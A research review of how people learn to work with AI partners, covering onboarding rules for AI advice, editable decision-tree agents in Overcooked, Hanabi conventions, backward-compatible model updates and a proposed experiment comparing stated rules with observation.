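In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied decisions in which a person sees an AI's answer before giving their own. People usually have some habit about when to use the AI's answer and when to ignore it. A rule is worth teaching only where that habit leads to avoidable mistakes.

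Their method, IntegrAI, starts from a set of past cases. For each one it needs to know whether the AI was right, whether a person working alone was right, and whether a person who could see the AI's answer chose to use it. The last item records the habit. The method then looks for regions, which are groups of similar cases where one instruction ("use the AI" or "ignore it") would beat the habit. The gain from a region N is

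G(N) = Σ (loss from the habit − loss from the rule)

summed over the cases in N, where a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer 0. In one region of exam questions about marketing, the AI was right 92% of the time and people were right 40% of the time. Suppose people use the AI on a random half of 100 such questions. They get about 46 + 20 = 66 right, so the habit costs 34 errors. Always using the AI costs 8, and the gain is 26.

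To find such groups, the software converts each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases get similar numbers. A region contains every case that satisfies

‖w ∘ (z − c)‖ < γ

Here z is the case's numbers together with the AI's answer, c is the centre of the region, γ is its radius, and w sets how much each number counts. The algorithm adjusts c, γ and w to increase the gain. It penalises regions that are too small, too large, or too mixed to support a single instruction. After finding a good region, it treats the region's instruction as part of people's habit and searches again, so the next region has to add something new.

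A language model then describes each region, using captions of 15 cases inside it and 5 outside. In one example, the region held pictures of highways at night with no cars. The first description did not mention that the road was empty, because the captions mention cars only when there are some. The software then searched for the outside case that best fitted the description, which was a busy city street at night, and the inside case that fitted it worst. The model tried again with these two cases added, and after two rounds the description specified an uncongested highway. The outside cases can make a description more precise. In a test on photographs that all contained an apple, the model wrote "fruit" without them and "apple" with them.

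The last step is *onboarding*, which means teaching a person about the AI before they work with it. Each person first reads a card giving the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on some types of case. They then take one lesson per region. In each lesson, the person answers an example with the AI's answer in view and finds out whether each was right. They then read the region's description, the instruction, and how accurate people and the AI are in that region, and can browse more examples. They repeat any lessons they got wrong.

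In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, participants saw examples and then had to describe the regions themselves. Only half described them accurately, and those people performed significantly better afterwards. They may have been better at the task anyway, but the result gave the researchers a reason to supply the descriptions.

### Blurred traffic lights

In the first study, people looked at blurred photographs taken from a car and said whether each one showed a traffic light. The AI drew a box round any light it detected and showed its confidence. Mozannar and colleagues collected 400 examples from 25 people, used statistical models to estimate how people would have answered the remaining cases, and found ten regions. They then tested four groups of 50 people on sets of 20 images. Two of the groups worked under two conditions each.

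| Condition | Accuracy | How often people chose "Use AI Answer" |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | – |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 16.5% |
| With practice and feedback only | 80.4% | 24.4% |
| With the full lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% |
| With a recommendation on each image, no lessons | 81.4% | 21.4% |
| With the full lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 66.5% |

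The full lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with using the AI without them (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). People also answered faster, in 5.9 seconds instead of 7.8.

It is much less clear that the rules produced the improvement. People who only practised and got feedback scored 2.2 points lower than people who had the full lessons, with a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way. The two groups' examples also came from different methods of finding regions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the descriptions.

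The descriptions were very vague. One region was described as "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which nobody could use to decide whether a particular photograph belonged to it. The regions may not have been very meaningful either. In a separate test, the researchers simulated an AI and people with known strengths and weaknesses, and checked whether the method could recover them. For road images, the match was 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lessons may have worked mainly by showing people that the AI handles blur better than they had assumed.

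Recommendations during the task didn't add to the benefit of the lessons. People who had both lessons and recommendations chose the AI's answer on two-thirds of the images, and their accuracy was close to the AI's.

### Exam questions

The second study used multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT. The researchers picked five subjects in which GPT-3.5 was unusually accurate, five in which it was unusually inaccurate and four in between. Participants answered 15 questions per condition, and the lessons covered seven regions.

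| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 75.0% |
| With the full lessons | 74.4% |
| With recommendations, no lessons | 69.8% |
| With both | 73.7% |

The lessons had no detectable effect. The standard errors are consistent with anything from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 5. Recommendations without lessons were associated with a drop of about 5 points and an extra six seconds per question. Mozannar and colleagues call this drop weakly significant, but the corrected p-value is 0.101, so it could reasonably be due to chance.

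They suggest that the lessons failed because the AI was much more accurate than the people, and because its explanations often included a statement that it couldn't answer, which already serves as a warning to be careful.

The card is another likely reason. Everyone read it, including the comparison group, and for this task it listed the AI's accuracy by subject, such as 86% in psychology and sociology and 42% in global facts. The comparison group therefore already had a fair set of rules for when to rely on the AI, and the lessons repeated much of it. By contrast, part of the traffic-light card was useless. It gave the AI's accuracy as 62% for images with one to four lights and 86% for images with none, but a person who knew how many lights there were wouldn't need the AI.

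A warning also helps only people who can do better without the AI. Someone who would get 30% of the global-facts questions right on their own is still better off using the AI's answers, which are right 42% of the time.

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested whether the failure on exam questions arose because the AI's errors had no pattern worth teaching. For each subject, they measured its share of all the errors and its ratio of wrong to right answers. Among the health subjects, two had at least one wrong answer for every two right ones and together contained 36.7% of the errors, so there were patterns to teach.

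IntegrAI was not especially good at describing known patterns, though. A language model graded its descriptions against the true patterns from 1 to 5, and IntegrAI's best average score was 3.25. Giving a language model all the failed questions and asking what they had in common scored as high as 4.47, although this method scored below 4.47 on most sets of questions.

Stringham and colleagues also argue that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure, because a person may know that the AI will fail and still not know the answer. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI on each of 20 questions, taught them the original descriptions, and asked again about the same questions. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating the AI's failures (p = 0.0009). Everyone was taught, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students and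 friends from the researchers' network, who may have tried harder than strangers would.

The average includes some large declines. Correct predictions rose from 13% to 87% for global facts but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Each figure is based on very few questions. Still, the AI got fewer than half the questions right in moral scenarios and machine learning, so people most needed a warning there. Stringham and colleagues think that people matched questions to descriptions that didn't really apply, which would mean that even an accurate rule can mislead people who can't tell when to use it.

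*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) recommends showing people a running record of where the AI has succeeded and failed, by subject, instead of relying only on a fixed summary beforehand. Its human–AI teams answered 81.7% of questions correctly, compared with about three quarters for the best available AI answer chosen with hindsight. This is good evidence that people can improve on AI answers, but it doesn't show that a running record would help them do so.

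### Why taking advice differs from acting together

A person who receives advice has to judge whether the AI is more likely to be right than they are. They can already see its answer on the screen, so they don't need to predict it. The answer stays the same whatever the person does, and a mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next.

In a joint task, the value of an action depends on what the partner does. Alice can rely on Bob in the five-ball game because he always follows his scheme, but knowing this doesn't help her. She needs to know which number makes him take ball 1. Likewise, knowing that an AI is usually right about marketing doesn't tell anyone what it will answer. Timing also matters less when people are taking an AI's advice than when they are working alongside it. People could spend 20 seconds on an exam question without the question changing, but a cook who stops to think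 may find that the agent has taken the last plate.

The traffic-light result is therefore weak evidence that behavioural rules help people coordinate, and the exam result is equally weak evidence against it.

In the surveillance mission run by Bowers and colleagues, the most valuable information about the agent included both how it made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than the person. Knowing its weaknesses helps a person decide which jobs to take on themselves. Training with the agent beforehand helped people form strategies sooner. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with structured practice and time to experiment.

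A student thesis, *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024), offers minor evidence on rules about who decides what. In it, 40 people supervised a simulated firefighting robot, which passed decisions it rated as too morally sensitive to the person and made the rest itself. Half the participants saw a detailed explanation of each case, and half saw a general rule. The groups didn't differ significantly in trust, satisfaction or how often they overrode the robot's choice of who should decide. Both groups had explanations, so the study can't show whether a rule is better than no explanation. Some of the rules were also misleading. In one case, the robot handed the decision to the person with a message that sensitivity exceeds the limit in 30.77% of such cases, which would lead most readers to expect the robot to decide.

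### Letting people edit the agent's tree

In their Overcooked study, Paleja and colleagues let some participants control the AI's rules. They assigned 50 people to five conditions, ten in each. Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens, knowing the aim was to score as high as possible in the last round.

| Condition | Agent | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Decision tree | The person saw the tree and could change it |
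| Automatic adaptation | Decision tree | The agent trained for five minutes on a model of the person's play, then the person saw the tree |
| Visible tree | Decision tree | The person saw the tree, which never changed |
| Hidden tree | The same unchanging tree | The person saw nothing |
| Opaque agent | Neural network | The person saw nothing |

Editors could add or remove tests, change which fact a test checked, and change the actions and their probabilities at the ends of the branches. The tree could have up to 16 leaves, and there was no time limit. The edited tree combined rules the agent had learned with rules its partner had written, and the agent followed it exactly.

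Comparing the visible and hidden trees is the most direct test of sharing rules, because the agent was identical. Seeing the tree did not measurably improve scores, but with ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Two of the explanations for the disappointing Minecraft results don't apply here. People read these very small trees between rounds, so the rules didn't come too late and reading them took no time away from cooking. A more likely reason for the lack of improvement is that these agents were not very good, since knowing what a weak partner will do lets a person work around it but doesn't make it more useful.

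Changing the tree did help in one of the two kitchens, Optional Collaboration, where the cooks could work separately or share ingredients. People who could edit the tree scored significantly higher in the last round than people who could only look at it. Scores also rose significantly from the first round to the fourth with editing and with automatic adaptation (p < 0.01 for each), but not in the other conditions. These were separate tests on groups of ten, so they don't establish that editors improved more than the others.

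In the other kitchen, Forced Coordination, a barrier separated the cooks, so they had to pass things across it. No group improved significantly. Editors' scores dropped after the first round and then recovered. Paleja and colleagues compare this with human teams, which often get worse while members work out their roles. The first edits may also have made the agent worse. In the last two rounds, a few editors beat the best score anyone achieved with the opaque agent.

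Editing suited some people much better than others. In Optional Collaboration, people familiar with decision trees improved more and scored higher in the last round. Participants gave the editing screen an average usability score of 58, with a standard deviation of 28. Some rated it above 75, which the researchers count as good, and others below 35. Most participants were students with an engineering background, so the general public would probably struggle more.

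The benefit of editing could come from knowing the rules, having a better agent, or having spent time thinking about strategy. If the edited agent also did better with a stranger who had never seen its rules, the improvement would come more from the agent's skill than from shared understanding.

The opaque agent had the best results overall. In the last round, it scored significantly higher than the visible and hidden trees in both kitchens, and significantly higher than the edited trees in Forced Coordination but not in Optional Collaboration. This isn't a fair test of readable against opaque agents, because the opaque agent's neural network had scored far higher in training and the editors had to start from the weaker tree. The agents' ratings were closer than their scores. In Optional Collaboration, people found working with an edited agent more fluent than with the hidden tree or the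 automatically adapted one, and their ratings of the edited and opaque agents didn't differ significantly.

People may not have to edit a tree by hand. Paleja and colleagues suggest that ordinary language might be easier, and the language model in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* already repairs the tree itself. With simulated partners, the repaired trees scored about 8% more on average than unrepaired trees. Tests with simulated partners may not show which changes help humans, though. The 20 human volunteers had the highest average reward in all five kitchens with the version that predicts its partner's behaviour and acts on the prediction, but with simulated partners, a version that doesn't act on the prediction did best in six out of ten settings. A person who could approve or reject each repair might catch changes that help only in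 simulation, but the volunteers in this trial weren't given that role.

### Scoring well without working together

Paleja and colleagues also question whether the opaque agent was collaborating at all. They programmed two simple strategies for Optional Collaboration. In one, each cook made single-ingredient soups alone, and the pair scored 306. In the other, the cooks passed ingredients across the central counter to make mixed soups, which earn more, and scored 408. The opaque agent, a neural network, averaged 295 with its simulated partner, about the same as the cooks working alone. People who played with it didn't score much higher.

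The agent may have learned to work alone because about a third of its practice partners acted completely at random. If it waits for such a partner to hand over a tomato, it may wait for the whole game, so it gets more reward by doing the task itself.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A pair could also reach 295 by cooperating badly, and a similar total doesn't show who did the work. The number of handovers, or the share of jobs each partner completed, would be better evidence.

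The researchers saw the same problem more directly in a different kitchen, with an agent released publicly by Carroll and colleagues. When the person put an onion on the counter for the agent to pass along, the agent froze for about 80% of the remaining time and the pair scored 0. When the person stopped attempting handovers and cooked alongside the agent, the pair scored 40, so the person had learned to coordinate with it only by keeping out of its way.

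We therefore can't judge how well a team coordinated from its score alone. Subtracting what the partners could earn by working separately helps. In Optional Collaboration, the cooperative strategy earns 408 − 306 = 102 points more than independent work, while the neural network and its simulated partner earn 11 points less. That pair's raw score is still much higher than that of the original tree and its partner.

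If an agent does its own work whatever its partner does, a person who reads its rules has little to gain beyond fewer collisions. A test of sharing those rules might then show hardly any change in score, even if the rules were true and the person understood them perfectly. Early scores could also make a useful change look harmful, since an agent that starts accepting handovers may score lower at first while its partner learns to make them.

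However, people also scored higher with the opaque neural network than with any of the trees in Forced Coordination, where neither cook could finish a soup alone. Independent work therefore can't fully explain the network's results.

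## Do the benefits carry over to new tasks, new partners and updated agents?

In most of these experiments, people immediately used what they had learned about an agent, with the same agent and on the same task. In ordinary use, a rule would have to stay useful for longer. *Transfer* means that a benefit found with one task, partner or agent version also appears with another. It can involve four different changes.

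| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The layout | A person who knows how the agent works in one kitchen starts cooking with it in another |
| The task | The agent that fetched onions for soup now clears tables |
| The agent | The person gets a new partner from a different training run or a different developer |
| The version | The developer retrains the agent overnight, and it comes back under the same name |

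### The same rule in a new layout

Each game of Hanabi uses a newly shuffled deck, so the participants in Hu and Sadigh's experiment applied the agent's rule to a card order that nobody had described to them. This is about the easiest test of whether the benefits carry over to new tasks. The agent had also trained on shuffled decks, so there was no reason for its rule to be less accurate with a new one, and a rule about colour hints doesn't depend on the order of the cards.

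The Overcooked experiments don't test whether the benefits carry over to a new kitchen. Paleja and colleagues' agent followed a different decision tree in each of two kitchens, and Guan and colleagues' volunteers agreed on a new plan for each of five. In the table-carrying study, the robot's explanation about its camera might have helped people in another room, but participants only used one.

The teaching games of Sumers and colleagues come closer to testing transfer, because the objects on the screen changed between rounds and only some messages stayed useful. A behavioural rule likewise carries over only if the new layout contains the things it mentions. "If there is an onion on the middle counter, the agent takes it" doesn't help a partner predict the agent's behaviour in a kitchen without a middle counter.

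A more general rule, such as "it takes the nearest onion", avoids this problem if the rule is true. But a rule can be too general to predict much, like the household agents' law "Plan Before Acting".

### How many surprises to expect

A rule can also make sense in the new layout but be wrong more often. Its fidelity, or how often it matches what the agent does, was measured in one set of situations, and the agent may behave differently in others, particularly if they were not in its training.

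If a rule has fidelity f and the agent makes n moves, the person should expect

surprises = n(1 − f)

Over 60 of the agent's moves, a fidelity of 95% means about 3 surprises and a fidelity of 80% means about 12. The two-player Hanabi games that Dizdarević and colleagues published average about 65 moves. The agent would make half of those, so 60 of its moves span a little under two games. In a single game, the person would meet one or two surprises at 95% fidelity and six or seven at 80%.

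A layout doesn't have to be very different to cause a drop of this size. Suppose a rule is right 95% of the time in familiar situations and half the time in unfamiliar ones, and a third of the agent's moves now fall in unfamiliar situations. In 60 moves, the agent will surprise the person 2 times in the 40 familiar situations and 10 times in the 20 unfamiliar ones. Those 12 surprises bring the rule's overall fidelity down to 80%, although it is still right 95% of the time in the situations where somebody checked it.

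The total number of surprises doesn't show how hard they are to deal with. If all ten new ones come from the same cause, such as a second stove that the agent always ignores, one more sentence would cover them, but ten unrelated surprises would need ten.

A person who kept count could notice the change fairly soon. If moves that the rules don't predict occur independently, the chance of seeing at least two in the agent's first ten moves is 9% at a fidelity of 95% and 62% at 80%. Few people keep count while cooking, though, and people who believe a rule may not treat exceptions as evidence against it.

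### The same agent in a new task

Someone who changes basketball teams still knows how to dribble and only has to learn the new team's signals. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, built an agent on this idea. They split its policy into a part for the task, which it uses with everyone, and a separate part for each partner:

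π_i(a | s) = g(a | s) · h_i(a | z) / Z_i

Here g is the task part. It gives each action a in situation s a probability and passes on a summary of the situation, z. The partner part, h_i, uses z to give action probabilities for working with partner i. Dividing by Z_i makes the results add up to 1.

Their simplest task works like the lever game. Two partners each pull one of four levers, and they score a point if they both pull the same good lever. Suppose levers 2 and 4 are good. The task part gives each of those levers a probability of 0.5 and the others 0. If partner i usually pulls lever 2, the partner part might give lever 2 0.9 and lever 4 0.1. The products are 0.45 and 0.05, which become 0.9 and 0.1 after the division. If only lever 2 were good, the task part would give it 1, and the partner part would make no difference.

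Nothing forces a network to divide its knowledge in this way, so the training includes a penalty. It grows as the task part moves away from the agent's average behaviour across all its partners:

D(s) = Σ |g(a | s) − (1/n) Σ π_i(a | s)|

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over the n partners. Whatever the agent does with everyone ends up in the task part, and whatever it does only with some partners ends up in theirs.

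Shih and colleagues tested transfer by changing the task, freezing the agent's partner-specific parts and retraining its task part with half of the partners. They then paired the agent with the other half, who had never done the new task with it. It scored higher than a similar agent trained without the penalty, both in a lever task and in a game where one partner has to show the other where to place a block.

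The partners in these tests were programs that the researchers wrote to keep the same choices wherever the good options hadn't changed. The tests therefore show that an agent can use conventions that persist, but not whether conventions do persist. Shih and colleagues left Hanabi out of these tests because they saw no straightforward way to alter the game while preserving its symmetries.

One experiment tested persistence in 23 pairs of people. The partners sat in separate rooms and could communicate only by seeing each other's choice after each try. They had five tries at three sets of levers, then moved on to three new sets. Two sets in each half had two good levers, so partners who each picked one of these at random would match half the time.

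The good levers were the same two as before in one of these sets and different in the other. Pairs matched much more often on their first try when the good levers were the same, which suggests that they had kept their earlier choice.

This is decent evidence that people carry conventions into a new task, but only into the parts that haven't changed. A pair that had settled on "take the leftmost good lever" could have used that rule with the different levers too. The lower scores with those levers suggest that many pairs had learned which lever to pull without agreeing on a general rule, or that the two partners had drawn different rules from the same choices. If someone had told both partners the same general rule, they could have matched in both sets.

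The mathematical model behind Shih and colleagues' agent leaves out this possible advantage. Stating a behavioural rule is useful because the rule covers many situations at once, but the model assumes that a partner's choice in one situation gives no information about the partner's choices in others.

The human experiment also involved no AI partner and no stated rules, so it does not show whether people expect an agent to keep its habits in a new task as a human partner would. The agent may not keep them, because developers often retrain an agent for a new task, and separate training runs of the same five-ball game produced different conventions.

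### A different agent

People seem to carry their expectations from one agent to another even when they shouldn't, as they did with Outer's hints in the public Hanabi games. Some of Hu and Sadigh's participants may have done the same with a stated rule, after reading about one instructed agent and then meeting another that followed the opposite convention. The published averages combine these people with the rest, so the experiment can't show how much harm the wrong rule did.

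Agents trained by the same method don't necessarily follow the same rules either. Fukushima and Puphal examined a series of such agents. Level 1 learns to read past moves only literally, and each later level can read more into them. When level-5 agents played a card straight after a colour hint about it, the card failed 40 percentage points less often than the literal odds predicted. For level-1 agents, the difference was 1 point. The rule "a colour hint means play" would therefore suit a partner of the level-5 agent far better than a partner of the level-1 agent.

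Human players solve this problem by teaching everyone the same conventions. Fukushima and Puphal compared two non-overlapping collections of games from the same online community. The situations in which players beat the literal odds, and by how much, were almost the same in both (a correlation of 0.97). This is what one would expect if players can take a taught convention from one partner to the next, but some people may appear in both collections, so it isn't a clean comparison of strangers. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that the conventions are a collection of techniques which players mix according to their strength, so partners still have to work out which ones the other knows.

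Developers could try the same solution by training many agents, for example with instructRL, to follow one published instruction. A person would then need to read the rule only once. Hu and Sadigh's participants each played a single game with the rule they had read, so the results don't show how well people would do with a second agent that followed it.

### A later version of the same agent

An update can invalidate what a person has learned about an AI even when it makes the AI more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that she can trust a system's predictions for elderly patients. A new version is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but she doesn't know that its remaining errors concern elderly patients.

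They tested this in an online game about boxes on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin labelled each box as defective or not, and the worker either accepted the label or used a perfect checking tool. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, while using the tool earned nothing. The researchers set the correct answers at random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the boxes themselves. They could only learn to predict Marvin's errors, which followed a pattern such as "blue squares". Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every label would earn nothing on average.

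After 75 of the 150 boxes, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. Others got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on boxes it used to get right. Teams with the compatible update did better than teams with no update, but teams with the incompatible one did worse, because workers had to learn a new pattern of errors.

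Under these payments, following an outdated rule can cost a worker most of their earnings. Out of 100 boxes, a worker who knows the original pattern checks the 20 that Marvin gets wrong and accepts the other 80, which earns $3.20. If an updated Marvin gets only 15 wrong, but all of them are among the 80 he used to get right, a worker who carries on as before accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns $2.60 − $2.40 = $0.20. After a compatible update, the same worker would still earn $3.20, or $3.40 after noticing the improvement.

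Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

In this example, the incompatible update scores 65/80, or 0.81. When the researchers trained ordinary prediction models for medicine, lending and criminal justice, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000, compatibility averaged between 0.40 and 0.76. Most updates add less data, so these figures may overstate how incompatible updates usually are. Developers can also reduce incompatibility by adding a training penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. In tests on the same kinds of data, this improved compatibility somewhat with almost no loss of performance, though full compatibility could reduce performance much more.

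The workers in the game had found the pattern themselves, without reading a rule, so the experiment shows that updates can harm people with an outdated mental model, however they formed it. Telling the workers the new pattern when the update arrived might have prevented much of the damage.

When an agent acts alongside a person, an update can break their coordination without introducing any errors. Suppose a developer retrains Bob from the five-ball game to take the ball whose number Alice says instead of the next one up. Each version plays perfectly with a partner who knows its rule, but if Alice still follows the old rule, the new Bob takes the wrong ball every time. A compatibility score for joint tasks would have to count how often the new version does the same thing as the old one in the same situation.

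Changing an agent's behaviour in one situation can also change it in others. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked Hanabi agents from playing cards in one situation where conventions mattered a lot, the agents played some of those cards in other situations instead. A note to partners that described only the blocked behaviour would have left out this shift.

### Showing people what has changed

A developer could also show people the old and new versions at work. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this with 280 people and an agent that moves around a small board, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves. The software then replaced its policy with another from a ready-made set, choosing the one that agreed best with their corrections. This often helped, but not always. One group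 received only a notice and had to take the new version. The other three saw the two versions side by side and chose which to keep:

- on the board where they had just given corrections
- on a board picked at random
- on the board where the two versions' scores differed most

The researchers judged each choice by which version was better on the board with the corrections, and separately by which was better on average over 18 boards. People who saw the corrected board again did best on the first measure, although their lead over the notice-only group wasn't significant. People who saw the board with the biggest difference did significantly better than every other group on the 18-board measure, which is the one that matters for transfer.

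The gap was widest when the update had made the agent worse overall. In these cases, people who saw the biggest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the corrected board again. The second group may have done worse because they had seen only that board, and an update can improve the agent on one board while making it worse on most others. This group also gave the highest ratings to the statement that the display helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent.

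A developer might not know enough to find the most informative board. The software picked it using the same scoring formula that defined the right answers, which requires the developer to know exactly what the user wants.

Participants in this study judged an agent that worked alone, so better judgements might not lead to better coordination. They also saw the agent's behaviour but didn't read any rules. Still, the result suggests that a note about an update should describe the situations in which the new version differs most from the old one, even if other situations prompted the change.

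### When people keep following an old rule

A note about an update helps only if people read it. Otherwise they have to notice from experience that the old rule no longer works, and research on instructed learning suggests they can be slow to do so.

Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009), in *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, had people choose repeatedly between options that paid off with different probabilities. They wrongly told participants that one option was the most or least likely to pay off. Participants kept choosing in line with what they had been told, even though their own results contradicted it. Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, replicated the effect.

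False information can leave people worse off than no information. In *Confirmation Bias in the Course of Instructed Reinforcement Learning in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders*, the healthy comparison group chose the better of two options 69% of the time in their first ten tries when they had no instruction about the pair. With another pair that had the same odds but came with a false instruction, they did so 48% of the time, about the same as guessing.

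Doll and colleagues considered two explanations. People might learn the true odds but follow the instruction anyway when they choose, or the instruction might distort the learning itself. The model that fitted best was of the second kind, a confirmation bias in which people give more weight to results that agree with the instruction than to results that disagree.

A small calculation shows how strong such a bias can be. Suppose a person keeps an estimate V of how often an option pays off, and moves it a little towards 1 after each success and towards 0 after each failure. For the recommended option, the person multiplies the upward steps by k and divides the downward steps by k. If the option really pays off with probability p, the estimate settles around

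V = k²p / (k²p + 1 − p)

Without a bias, k is 1 and V equals p. If k is 2, a person comes to see an option that pays off 30% of the time as paying off 63% of the time. They would keep preferring it to an option that pays off 60% of the time, however long they played.

An outdated rule about an agent could persist in the same way. Someone who has read that a colour hint makes the agent play a card might remember the times it did and dismiss the other times as mistakes. This is an inference, because the participants in these experiments had no partner and chose between options with random payoffs. The nearest evidence about AI concerns advice. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) describes how people can follow incorrect advice from computer aids, and notes that this tendency, known as automation bias,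 varies a lot from person to person.

The risk probably depends on how much the agent has changed. An agent that has switched to the opposite convention contradicts the old rule nearly every time, which is much clearer evidence than an option that still yields a reward now and then. An agent that follows the old rule 80% of the time is closer to the situation in the experiments, because most of what the person sees still supports the rule. Partial changes may therefore be harder to notice, although each one does less harm.

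It might help to tell people how much to trust what they see the agent do. In *Adaptive behaviour and feedback processing integrate experience and instruction in reinforcement learning*, people switched to another choice after negative feedback 16% of the time when told that feedback was reliable and 12% of the time when told it was unreliable, although its actual reliability was the same. A rule sheet could similarly give the agent's version number and tell people to trust the agent's actions over the sheet if they conflict. The evidence for this is thin, because the experiment had only 15 participants and the instruction made no significant difference to how accurately they chose after the correct answers changed.

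## What would a decisive experiment look like?

None of the experiments so far varied both what people read about a learned agent and how long they watched it. An experiment that varied both could show whether a stated rule still helps once people have had a fair chance to learn by watching the agent.

Hanabi would suit the experiment well, because the agent's conventions can be arbitrary, misunderstandings lower the score and players take turns. If sharing a rule didn't help in Hanabi, there would be little reason to expect it to help in a faster game where people can see what the agent is doing. A benefit in Hanabi might not carry over to such a game, though.

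### One agent and six groups

The researchers would train one agent and freeze it, so that everyone plays with the same partner. Otherwise a better score might come from a better agent, as it could have in the trial of HAPLAN.

Pilot participants would play a few hundred games with the frozen agent. The researchers would extract rules from some of these games and use the others to measure fidelity, meaning how often the rules correctly predict the agent's moves. The games need human players because people give different hints than a copy of the agent would. If the rules correctly predict 90% of 1,000 moves, the true figure is probably within about 2 percentage points of that, or slightly more because moves in the same game are related. Without a fidelity figure, if sharing the rules didn't improve coordination, the researchers couldn't tell whether the rules were wrong or people couldn't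 use them.

A computer would then assign each participant at random to one of six groups:

| Games watched | Text before playing |
|---|---|
| One | None |
| One | True rule |
| Ten | None |
| Ten | True rule |
| One | Control text |
| One | Inaccurate rule |

Testing people with and without the rule after each amount of watching shows whether watching can replace the rule. Suppose the rule adds 6 points after one game and 1 point after ten. An experiment with only the short observation would show the 6-point gain, but not that people could have learned most of the rule by watching.

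The viewing lengths of one and ten games are based on how often rare behaviour appears. The agent makes about 32 moves in a game, so a person who watches one game has a 19% chance of never seeing a branch that applies on 5% of moves. Over ten games, the chance of missing a branch that applies on 1% of moves is about 4%. At five seconds a move, ten games last 54 minutes. The other groups would need an unrelated task to fill that time, or they would start playing less tired than the group that watched ten games.

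### A control text and an inaccurate rule

The real wording would depend on what the agent had learned, but the three texts might look like this:

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| True rule | If you hint a colour, the agent plays the newest card you pointed to. If you hint a rank, it keeps the cards you pointed to. |
| Inaccurate rule | If you hint a rank, the agent plays the newest card you pointed to. If you hint a colour, it keeps the cards you pointed to. |
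| Control text | If you hint a colour, the agent learns which cards have that colour. If you hint a rank, the agent learns which cards have that rank. |

Each has 26 words. The control text only repeats the rules of Hanabi, so it can't help anyone predict the agent.

Most experiments on explanations compare them with no explanation, according to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018). That comparison can't separate the effect of what the explanation says from the effect of having something to read.

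In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice cases, one group saw only the correct answer, a second saw the answer with an empty explanation as a control, and a third saw it with a real explanation. An empty explanation might be that claiming at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run, while a real one would be that this person will live a long time and should therefore wait for a higher monthly payment.

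Participants then answered ten more cases without help. Their average error was 2.5 years after real explanations, 2.9 after none and 3.1 after empty ones. Real explanations reduced error significantly compared with empty ones (p = 0.0025) but not compared with none (p = 0.07). Measured by bonus payments, real explanations did better than both. The result can depend on the comparison, so an experiment needs both a group with a control text and a group with no text.

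Participants were equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were real or empty. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier chess-puzzle experiment by the same researchers, also found better scores with real explanations but no significant difference in satisfaction. Satisfaction questionnaires therefore can't show whether a rule works.

Participants' expectations can also affect the results. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes two experiments on whether people perform differently just because they believe an adaptive AI is helping them. All six groups should therefore get the same introduction to the agent.

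The inaccurate rule tests whether people use what the text says. If they score as well with it as with the true rule, they either ignored both or gained something other than knowledge of the agent. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes earlier work in which deliberately wrong explanations made people less accurate at identifying birds with an AI's help. It points out that experiments like this measured joint accuracy, so the explanations might have changed people's trust in the AI without changing their understanding of it. The group with the inaccurate rule therefore needs a prediction test too. The researchers should also tell this group the truth afterwards and make sure the false rule doesn't reduce their pay.

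The text should have its own page before the game, because some Overcooked players didn't notice the written messages they received until late in the experiment. A quiz could check that people have read the text, but the researchers shouldn't exclude those who fail, because that would remove the least careful readers only from the groups that received a text. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this problem by quizzing people on the general instructions and excluding those who failed before assigning anyone to a condition.

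### Why each person should get only one condition

In a within-subject experiment, each person plays in every condition, which removes differences in skill between groups. If people's scores in two conditions correlate at 0.5, an experiment with 66 people can detect a difference that would otherwise require 264 people split between two groups.

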